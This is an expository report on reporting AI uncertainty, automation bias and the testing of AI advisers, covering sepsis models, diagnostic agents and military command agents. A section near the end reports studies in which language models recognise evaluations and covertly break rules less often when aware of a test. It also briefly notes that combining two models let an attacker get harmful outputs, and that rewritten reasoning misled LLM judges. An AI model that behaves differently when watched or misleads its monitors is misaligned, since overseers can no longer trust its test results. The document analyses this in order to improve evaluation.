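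Studies of whether displaying uncertainty improves decisions have had mixed results. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) cites three experiments by Marusich and colleagues in which displaying uncertainty improved performance, and one by Zhang and colleagues in which people adjusted their trust but did not perform significantly better. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighting the parts of machine-written code that were likely to be wrong made programmers more efficient, but highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability did not. This suggests that a display helps most when it shows people where to check.

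### Telling people which kind of uncertainty it is

In principle, a decision-maker should respond differently to chance and to ignorance. Holstein and colleagues tested whether people do, using house prices. Participants estimated a price, saw an AI estimate with a range around it, and could then revise their own figure. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the middle of the AI's range:

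reliance = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at $200,000, sees an AI estimate of $300,000 and settles on $250,000 has a reliance of 0.5.

In the first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses and could revise each estimate after seeing an AI's price range. Half were told that the width of the range came from natural variation in prices, and half that it came from gaps in the system's knowledge. People relied less on wider ranges, but the stated kind of uncertainty made no significant difference. They also revised their first estimate less when it was already inside the range.

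The second experiment also had 80 participants, who priced 16 homes each. Half saw only the overall range, and half also saw separate levels for natural variation and gaps in knowledge, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was almost the same in the two groups, at 0.48 and 0.45. Among those who saw separate levels, average reliance fell from 0.88 when both levels were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw separate levels more often rejected advice outright when it had a high level of uncertainty. This difference was statistically significant for natural variation and just short of significance for gaps in knowledge.

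The distinction still matters, mainly to someone who can find out more before deciding. The participants had to give a price without that option. They had also passed a test on the two concepts, which busy doctors might not do.

Clinicians report wanting different responses to the two kinds of uncertainty. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 Americans authorised to prescribe drugs. The survey concerned AI systems that prescribe by themselves, but one part asked what a clinician should see when such a system hands over a case. It described one scenario in which the evidence did not clearly favour any of several treatments, and another in which the system had seen too few similar patients.

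| What the clinician should see | Evidence favours no single treatment | Too few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Abstention was therefore three times as popular when the system lacked knowledge, though still short of a majority. Abstaining is meant to prevent automation bias, since showing a recommendation that has no sound basis may only draw the clinician towards it. However, a system that has seen few similar patients may still have detected something relevant, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and could report it without recommending a treatment.

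The survey measured preferences, mostly within one university hospital system, not the quality of decisions. The system can also give the preferred response only if it detects that it lacks knowledge. If it behaved like the networks in Young's two-region problem, which all gave the same answer without the information needed to determine it, it would present a confident recommendation when the clinicians wanted none.

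The clinicians seemed to understand how important calibration is. They rated two systems that hand cases over against one that never does, on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". The system that handed cases over based on calibrated confidence averaged 3.7. The one with uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.1, presumably because doctors might assume a case was fine if the system didn't hand it over.

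### When an underconfident display teaches better

The best display for making a decision may differ from the best one for learning to judge. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells shown in images were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI system's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 cells with neither feedback nor AI.

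All three groups of 100 people saw predictions from the same network, which was right about 94% of the time, but each group saw them in a different form. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were at least 90% or at most 10% for more than four-fifths of the cells. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

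Only the group that saw the underconfident display became better calibrated. Its reliability error, the calibration part of the Brier score, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. According to the researchers' fitted curve, when this group called a cell 90% likely to be a blast, it was a blast about 68% of the time at first and about 77% of the time at the end.

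The participants had become more cautious in general but had not learned which cells were hard. All three groups improved slightly at telling the cells apart, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. This explains why the well-calibrated display did not help. The novices were right about 70% of the time but often gave extreme probabilities. Near-certain probabilities can be justified for a network that is right 94% of the time, but novices who gave similar ones would risk being overconfident.

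A hospital's sepsis adviser should give accurate probabilities, because doctors use them to decide on treatment. The experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested people's judgement after the AI had gone, in one session and on one task, so it does not show that the adviser should understate its confidence. Dividing the log-odds by 2.6 would make the adviser more cautious, but it would also turn a correct 10% into 30%, and the doctor would treat a patient when she should wait. The paper warns against secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. It proposes keeping the calibrated probability available and labelling any version adjusted for teaching.

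### Automation bias when the number is on the screen

A stated probability does not prevent automation bias. In a crisis simulation for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people directed the American response to five imaginary confrontations with North Korea, with under two minutes for each. Everyone saw 25 warning indicators, and some also saw a risk assessment based on those indicators, supposedly from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators suggested a low risk, but the AI assessment gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended striking first.

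Among people whose AI system had performed well in all four earlier crises, 31.4% launched a nuclear strike, compared with 9.1% of people who had seen the system make one obvious mistake and 8.8% of people without AI. Both groups with AI saw the same number on the screen, so the difference between them came from what they believed about the system. Four good results were weak grounds for trust, since a system that is right 60% of the time has a 13% chance of being right four times in a row.

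Most of the participants had no relevant expertise, and the stakes in a survey are much lower than in a real launch decision. The study also had no comparison group with a human adviser, who might have swayed people just as much. The result still suggests an easy precaution: let operators see a system fail during training. Routine success makes them rely on it more. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the gap that opens when people's reliance on a system grows faster than the evidence for it. They suggest requiring users to write down their reasons for important decisions in their own words.

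Military training may offer some protection. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing tests.

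On the easier tasks with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all their trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. But cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%.

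The comparison does not show that training caused the difference. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after language models had become familiar. People who choose a military career may also differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the matched sample of the public made almost no distinction. This supports telling trained users what advice is based on. It also shows how much harm a false description could do, because the researchers assigned the descriptions independently of whether the advice was right, so the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

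Trusting a system too little can be as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Dreslin and Baweja note that officers had also reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. A more prominent warning about possible errors in the system might have made the crew even more likely to dismiss its output.

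### When there is no right answer to calibrate against

All of these experiments assume that trust in a system should match its reliability. Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol, in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this standard suits only "small-world" problems, in which the options, the possible outcomes and the goals are all known. In "large-world" problems, people may not know what could happen or even what they want. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the theory of expected utility, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to such situations.

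In one example, a walker at a fork in the trail asks an AI system which path is shorter, and it correctly tells her the left one. She takes it, gets caught in a storm with no trees for shelter, and slips and injures her head. Her trust matched the system's reliability perfectly, but the length of the path was the wrong thing to ask about.

Benk and Sokol identify three assumptions behind trust calibration that often fail outside small worlds. The first is that there is a correct answer against which to judge the system. The second is that the standard stays fixed, although advice can change what a person wants. The third is that the options and goals are already settled, although settling them is often the hardest part of a decision. Benk and Sokol would like AI systems to help people work out what they are deciding and how to decide it, as well as which option to choose.

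The theory of reliance needs more than better mathematics. Guo and colleagues use statistical decision theory to define appropriate reliance, assuming the value of each outcome is known and taking an ideal decision-maker as the benchmark. Benk and Sokol rightly answer that this works only once someone has defined the decision problem, including how to value each outcome. The sepsis example has the same limit, because a frail patient who wants to die at home may not accept the values it assigns to harms.

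However, large problems usually contain smaller ones that do have right answers. A president in a nuclear crisis faces open questions about aims and alternatives, but whether a missile is in flight is a matter of fact, and the president needs to know how often the sensors are right about it. The objection therefore limits what a reliability figure can settle, but the figure is still useful. A report can respect that limit by stating exactly which question the figure applies to. For example, a system that compares the lengths of two paths should display which one is shorter, not which one to take.

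### Judgement that does not fit into a percentage

Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, worry that numbers can crowd out professional judgement. According to Flynn's (2025) summary, they distinguish epistemic uncertainty from "hermeneutic" uncertainty, which arises when a situation allows several legitimate interpretations. A system might assess a patient's injuries with high confidence but miss signs that her partner is abusing her. Asking her about it at the wrong moment could put her in danger. A percentage can't express that difficulty, and a precise figure for the injuries may lead a clinician to think that nothing else needs attention.

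One proposal is to let professions decide how AI should express uncertainty. Groups of doctors, teachers or judges would agree on which kinds of uncertainty matter in their field and how to word them. In Flynn's example, a medical system would suggest paying attention to the patient's social circumstances and asking open-ended questions, instead of giving a diagnosis score.

The worry is justified where a number covers only the measurable part of a decision, but removing the number would create other problems. The doctor should know how likely it is that the patient has a broken rib, which is an ordinary factual question. Judgement without numbers is also hard to correct. The NATO officials' overconfidence was discovered only because they had given probabilities. A prompt to consider social circumstances could lose its effect if it appeared for every patient.

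The two approaches can be combined. A report might give a 90% probability of a fracture and add that the system has not considered how the injury happened. The second statement doesn't quantify the uncertainty, but it would remind the doctor to consider the cause of the injury herself.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this information for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, providers must supply instructions that state a system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well it performs for particular groups and explain how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias.

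A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives commanders and intelligence analysts no right to this information.

Instructions of this kind describe a system in general. LaRocco and colleagues, writing about American rules, call this "documentation transparency" and also want "inferential transparency", meaning information about each individual output. A doctor could know from the instructions that a system is 90% accurate without knowing that it was trained on data from only three patients like hers.

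Reporting a system's confidence in individual outputs may also affect who is blamed for harm. The clinicians in the survey considered cases in which a doctor had reviewed and approved an AI prescription that harmed the patient. They held the doctor less responsible if the system had reported high rather than low confidence, though the difference was only 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5. This suggests that doctors could use high reported confidence as an excuse for approving a harmful prescription.

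### What reporting does about the four sources

A report on an opaque system can give its track record and list its inputs, but it does not show how the system weighed those inputs. This is why the officials in the tabletop exercise wanted a second, interpretable source even when they could ask an expert about the opaque one.

Reporting can show decision-makers what the evidence does not cover, though it cannot supply a missing theory. For a forecast of another government's intentions, an honest report might be that nobody has ever tested the system on a comparable crisis, which would tell a president more than a confidence score would.

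Reporting uncertainty can help most when data is poor, because developers and analysts often already know about the weakness. But readers can ignore a warning, as commanders did in the Iran campaign. A warning is more likely to work if it names something the reader can do, such as checking a recent image, and if the procedure allows time for it.

Reporting is weakest against manipulation, because an attacker may be able to change both the reported risk and the reported confidence. Hughes and colleagues did not cover manipulation in their study. Naming the sources behind each claim at least lets the reader check them. For example, a doctor who sees that an estimate depends on a single laboratory value can have it measured again.

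## What testing can establish

A doctor who relies on an AI sepsis adviser's good test results is inferring from the tested cases that it will also perform well on the next patient. That inference can be wrong even if the testers made no mistakes.

Engineers set out this inference in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects test evidence to a claim about how a system will behave in use. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide it into claims, evidence and argument. For a sepsis adviser, these might be:

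- **Claim:** Over the next six months, about 30% of the patients to whom the adviser gives a 30% risk will have sepsis.
- **Evidence:** Last winter, 60 of 200 such patients at this hospital had it.
- **Argument:** The hospital still uses the same version, the same laboratory equipment and the same definition of sepsis, and it still treats similar patients.

The argument linking the evidence to the claim is the easiest part to overlook. If the hospital buys a new blood analyser, the claim and the evidence stay the same, but the evidence may no longer support the claim. Richard and colleagues point out that testers always examine a particular version of a system under particular conditions, using a sample of cases and a particular measure of success. The argument is weaker if any of these differs from real use.

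### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose a hospital tests an adviser on 300 patients and finds no dangerous mistakes. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1%, that probability is 4.9%, and at higher rates it is lower, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A commander who has watched ten successful exercises can rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

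The rule assumes that each test adds new information. A developer might write 30 cases and reword each of them nine times to make 300. If the system always passes or fails all ten wordings of a case together, the 300 tests are only as informative as 30, and the limit is about 10%. Choosing among systems after the tests also makes the rule unreliable. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions that each fail on a different 1% of cases. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them will pass all 300 tests, and a hospital that sees only that version's record will think it safer than it is.

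The limit also applies only to cases like those in the tests. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients are newborns and the tests included none. The failure rate for everyone else may be below 1%, but if the system failed on every newborn, the overall rate could be almost 6%.

Many evaluations do not report this kind of uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues reviewed fairness tests of hiring software and found that 75% of the time, the results included no estimate of how much they might vary.

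### From a benchmark to the ward

Medical evidence about an AI adviser can come from five kinds of study, and each supports a different inference.

| Study | What a good result supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The system can answer questions like these | Whether it can work from real records |
| Outside validation | Its predictions hold for patients the developer did not choose | Whether they will hold on live data at the next hospital |
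| Silent trial | They hold for current patients, on live data | What doctors would do with them |
| Randomised trial | Using the system improved care where the trial took place | Whether the benefit will last or carry over elsewhere |
| Monitoring in use | Performance has held up so far | What would have happened without the system |

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers. It is inexpensive to run and lets people compare many systems, but a high score may be weak evidence of how well a system does clinical work. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases, and the ranking of models could even reverse. An overall score can also hide the most dangerous omissions. In a study described in the same review, Ismail and colleagues wrote five difficult scenarios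 and weighted each marking criterion by importance. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. A hospital that saw only an unweighted average would have missed this gap, though five scenarios are too few to estimate its size precisely.

In an outside validation, people other than the developer test the system on their own patients. In a silent trial, the system scores patients as they arrive, but the staff treating them don't see the scores. A silent trial reveals practical faults, such as laboratory results that reach the program too late. It also keeps the advice from changing the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose doctors can see a sepsis model's alerts, and it flags 100 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. If the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten of the other 80, whose organs are failing for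 unrelated reasons, a definition of sepsis based on those orders and organ failure will count 30 cases. As a result, 30% of the alerts will appear correct, when only 20% are.

Only a trial that compares care with and without the system can show whether it helps patients, and random assignment makes the two groups comparable. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so this alone did not prove a benefit. Results from 2026 covered the two years after screening, when doctors found 1.55 further cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and it took radiologists much less time.

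### Epic's first sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The researchers called this the first independent validation of the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

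The Michigan researchers mainly measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of stays and caught 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. Of the cases the model caught, doctors had not promptly treated 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

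In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had not miscalculated and attributed the gap to how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had relied on billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. Both figures could therefore be right, but doctors want to know who is becoming ill, and only the researchers' figure bears on that. In the terms of an assurance case, Epic's evidence used the wrong measure for the claim that mattered to hospitals.

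Later validations showed that one hospital's result can reveal little about how the model will perform at another. Tuttle and colleagues found published AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results for 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any single hospital.

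The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It also addresses the criticism that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on her order can score well without giving her new information.

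The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on the same patients in four health systems. The old version ran in the background while the new one produced the alerts. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's between 0.65 and 0.84. To test whether the new version did more than confirm what doctors already suspected, the researchers also counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The new version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

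These results are much better but have two important gaps. Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet, so the researchers left out people who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and the AUC does not measure how well the model would perform for them. The new version was also issuing alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would have made the model look more accurate. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without alerts, but the hospitals depended on them. After the switch to the new version, the researchers found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates, which makes a large distortion less likely.

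The study did not test whether either version saves lives, which a validation cannot establish. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a small randomised trial of alerts from Epic's first version in a Cleveland emergency department. Among 598 patients, the half whose doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The patients in the alert group also spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. A model that ranks patients poorly at one hospital may therefore still help at another where staff respond well to it, but even accurate alerts do not help if everyone ignores them. Wong and colleagues calculate that hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts from the new version to catch one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours.

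### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft published a much more ambitious test in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents to imitate a panel of doctors. It starts with the patient's initial complaint, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced this kind of simulated case because exam questions, unlike real patients, give a model all the relevant facts at once. The results below come from *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

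| | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients who went on to be inpatients | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. With about 300 cases in each set, random variation would move the system's scores by only four or five points either way. The physicians could consult reference materials, and those who worked on the difficult cases without these materials scored 22%. Microsoft estimates that the system's tests would also have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians'.

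Most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the difficult cases right at an estimated $8,400 each. Microsoft's coordination software added about four points and saved about $3,000 per case, but made no significant difference on the emergency cases. With the newer GPT-5.5, the software raised accuracy on the difficult cases from 72% to almost 87%, according to Inc. Russia. GPT-5.5 alone did worse on these cases than GPT-5. A hospital can't assume that a result for one combination of model and software will hold after either is replaced.

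The study is strong evidence that the system can beat a generalist working alone at solving written cases. Hospitals usually give cases this difficult to specialists or teams, and the comparison included neither. The system also questioned another AI agent, which answered from existing records, instead of a patient (*Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026)). A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or be too ashamed to answer it, and a doctor may notice something that nobody wrote down.

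The choice of cases also limits what these tests can establish. Every patient in the second set was ill enough to be admitted, and every journal case had a diagnosis worth publishing. A system that looked for serious disease in everyone would lose few points on either set, but it would cause many needless tests in a waiting room where most people can safely go home. Microsoft's next study should help, because it will test how well the system sorts patients in an emergency waiting room (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026)). Patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston who agree to take part will use the system alongside ordinary care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Google has already tested its system, AMIE, in real urgent-care visits while doctors watched.

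### Testing the doctor and the system together

Most hospitals plan to have a doctor hear the AI system's advice and then decide. Even a perfect comparison of doctors with the system would not test this arrangement, because their separate scores don't show how well the two will do together. Suppose the system is right about 83 of 100 cases, the doctor is right about 36, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right about 30 cases, only the system is right about 53, and only the doctor about 6. A doctor who always follows the system scores 83. One who follows it in a random half of the 59 cases where only one of them is right scores about 60, much better than she would do alone but much worse than the system.

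In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with that baseline, the combination tended to gain when the human was the stronger partner and lose when the AI was. It showed losses on tasks that involved a decision, while people creating something with AI, such as a text, did better. Today's systems are stronger on many tasks than those in the experiments. If this pattern holds, human involvement is now more likely to lower accuracy, unless people also learn when to defer.

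A benchmark can be a poor predictor of what people get out of a system. In an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models, given the scenarios directly, named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever source they liked. Users left out important details and often did not pick out the right suggestion when a model made it. Simulated users did better than real ones, so a developer who had tested the models only on simulated conversations would have missed much of the problem. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but confirming that would require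 a test with real users.

Doctors should be better at using such advice, but in two trials the value of GPT-4 to similar doctors depended on the task. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those with ordinary resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone did much better than either group. A 2025 trial by the same researchers tested decisions about treatment and care. Among its 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

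The largest test with real patients covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya (Korom et al., 2025). Some clinicians had a program that warned them of possible mistakes as they wrote their notes. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the program. The effect appeared only after Penda had coached its staff to act on the warnings, so a trial of the software alone would not have shown it. The reviewers judged written notes, which the program may have improved more than the care itself. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards.

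### Systems that recognise a test

Another weakness of tests of language models is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the two apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

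Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that it can. OpenAI models covertly broke rules less often when their reasoning showed awareness of a test, and more often when the researchers reduced that awareness. This evidence concerns concealment and rule-breaking, and doesn't show that a model also diagnoses sepsis more accurately when it recognizes a test. But an AI adviser might be more likely to admit skipping a source during a test than in real use, and a commander relying on it would want to know about that difference.

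The rule of three can mislead if a system behaves even slightly differently when it identifies a case as a test. Suppose an adviser makes a serious mistake in 3% of real cases but only 0.2% of cases it identifies as tests, and it identifies nine tests out of ten. It then has about a 23% chance of passing 300 tests without a serious mistake. If it could not identify tests, the chance would be about one in 9,000. Silent trials are a good remedy because the system receives the same live records as it would in normal use, so nothing in them indicates a test.

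### AI agents in military command

Armed forces are starting to adopt AI agents as advisers. These are even harder to test because they pursue a goal over many steps and choose which sources to consult and which tools to use. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised to test it rigorously.

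Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to examine what such a promise can mean. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices, and AI agents make all eight less likely to hold.

| Assumption behind established tests | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two similar-looking orders to move a unit can have very different consequences |
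| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its own sources |
| The system's links to other systems are fixed | New tools and agents can join after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early variation affects every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories change behaviour without a software update |
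| The objective stays the same | The agent reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents exchange messages that nobody specified |
| A human can supervise the system | Recommendations may arrive too fast to examine |

Test evidence can go out of date without anyone noticing. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The picture includes the agent's own inferences from earlier shifts, which the new officer cannot distinguish from observations. After a month, these accumulated inferences may affect the agent's advice more than anything in the original tests, but nothing prompts a new test because the software version hasn't changed.

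In another scenario, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound alone, but they assume different positions for the same forces, so the combined plan fails. Attackers can also exploit combinations of systems. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, two models each complied with less than 3% of harmful requests, but an attacker who used them together succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it shows why certifying each part separately is not enough.

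Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence cannot support a broad claim such as "this system gives sound operational advice". Narrower claims could be supportable once the methods for testing them mature:

- The system is reliable in one role, such as planning supplies, under stated conditions.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable.
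- A separate program checks the most consequential actions against fixed rules and blocks any that break them.
- Repeated runs on the same problem vary only within a measured range.

The third claim is the most useful for a commander, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour. A rule that no agent may change a target list without a named officer's approval holds whatever the agent has remembered or inferred. But such rules can cover only what someone can state exactly, and a program can't check a rule like "respect the commander's intent". The first claim depends on conditions that an enemy will try to change. The second often relies on another language model to judge the steps, and such judges can be misled. In one study, rewriting an agent's account of its reasoning without changing its actions raised a judge's false positives by up to 90%.

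The eight weaknesses are mostly deduced from how agents work, not from tests on fielded systems, and classified programmes may have better methods than the public record suggests. Even so, the deductions are enough to shift the burden of proof to anyone who cites 300 successful runs of an agent. They should have to explain why the runs count as independent and why the agent in the field is still the same as the one that passed the tests.

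Human supervision is the biggest gap in testing. Richard and colleagues did not assess how to test it, because that would require experiments on people. They note that officers may approve nearly every recommendation because the system is good or because approving has become a habit, and the approval rate alone does not distinguish the two. Recording each rejection and the reason would help. An exercise could also include some deliberately bad recommendations to measure how many the officers catch.

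### Evidence with an expiry date

No test can justify using a system indefinitely if the system or its surroundings keep changing. Richard and colleagues therefore propose that test evidence should expire under conditions set in advance, and that a particular person or body should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Someone would then have to keep renewing the decision to use the system.

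For the sepsis adviser, the evidence might expire after six months, or sooner if the supplier updates the model, the hospital changes its laboratory equipment, or the sepsis rate among patients with a 30% score moves outside an agreed range. Monitoring for drift would detect some of these changes. The owner might be the hospital's medical director. For an agent that accumulates memories, the owner could also keep a frozen copy of the version that passed its tests, run it alongside the current version on some live cases, and investigate if their advice differs.

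Choosing the conditions is difficult because nobody yet knows how much an agent's behaviour has to change before its old test results stop being informative. Richard and colleagues call this the main unresolved issue. A strict rule can also require more evidence than a hospital can collect. Suppose ten patients a week receive a score of 30% and the supplier updates the model every eight weeks. The hospital will have 80 outcomes for the current version when the next one arrives. If 24 of those patients had sepsis, the true rate is probably between 21% and 41%. That range barely justifies treating at a 20% threshold, and under a strict rule the hospital could no longer rely on this evidence after the update. The hospital could ask for fewer updates, or run each new version silently beside the old one until it has enough cases.

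The person named as the owner of an AI adviser also needs authority over it. A medical director who can't switch the adviser off can only take the blame for its mistakes. Similarly, an expiry date would change little if commanders could set it aside, as they did the age warnings in the Iran campaign.

### What evaluation does about the four sources

Testing can partly make up for not being able to see how an AI system reaches its advice, but a pass doesn't show whether the system passed for the right reasons. Tests that change one fact at a time can reveal some of its reasons.

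Where theory is weak, observed results can replace it for decisions that are made often and under stable conditions. They can't replace it for a first nuclear crisis, because more peacetime exercises would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in peacetime exercises, not in a crisis.

Outside validation is particularly good at exposing poor data, provided the testers define the outcome themselves. The Michigan researchers found the weakness in Epic's model because they did not rely on the billing codes that Epic had used. With those codes, they might have rated the model as highly as Epic did. No test, from the benchmark to the randomised trial, reveals errors that the testers share with the developer, such as overlooking sepsis cases that doctors everywhere tend to miss.

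Ordinary tests offer little protection against manipulation, because they measure average error and an adversary looks for the worst case. The rule of three does not apply when an opponent chooses the next case. Hospitals and armed forces can hire people to attack their systems, and those attacks should cover the whole decision process, including the staff who read the advice. Successful attacks reveal weaknesses they can fix, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that the system is secure.
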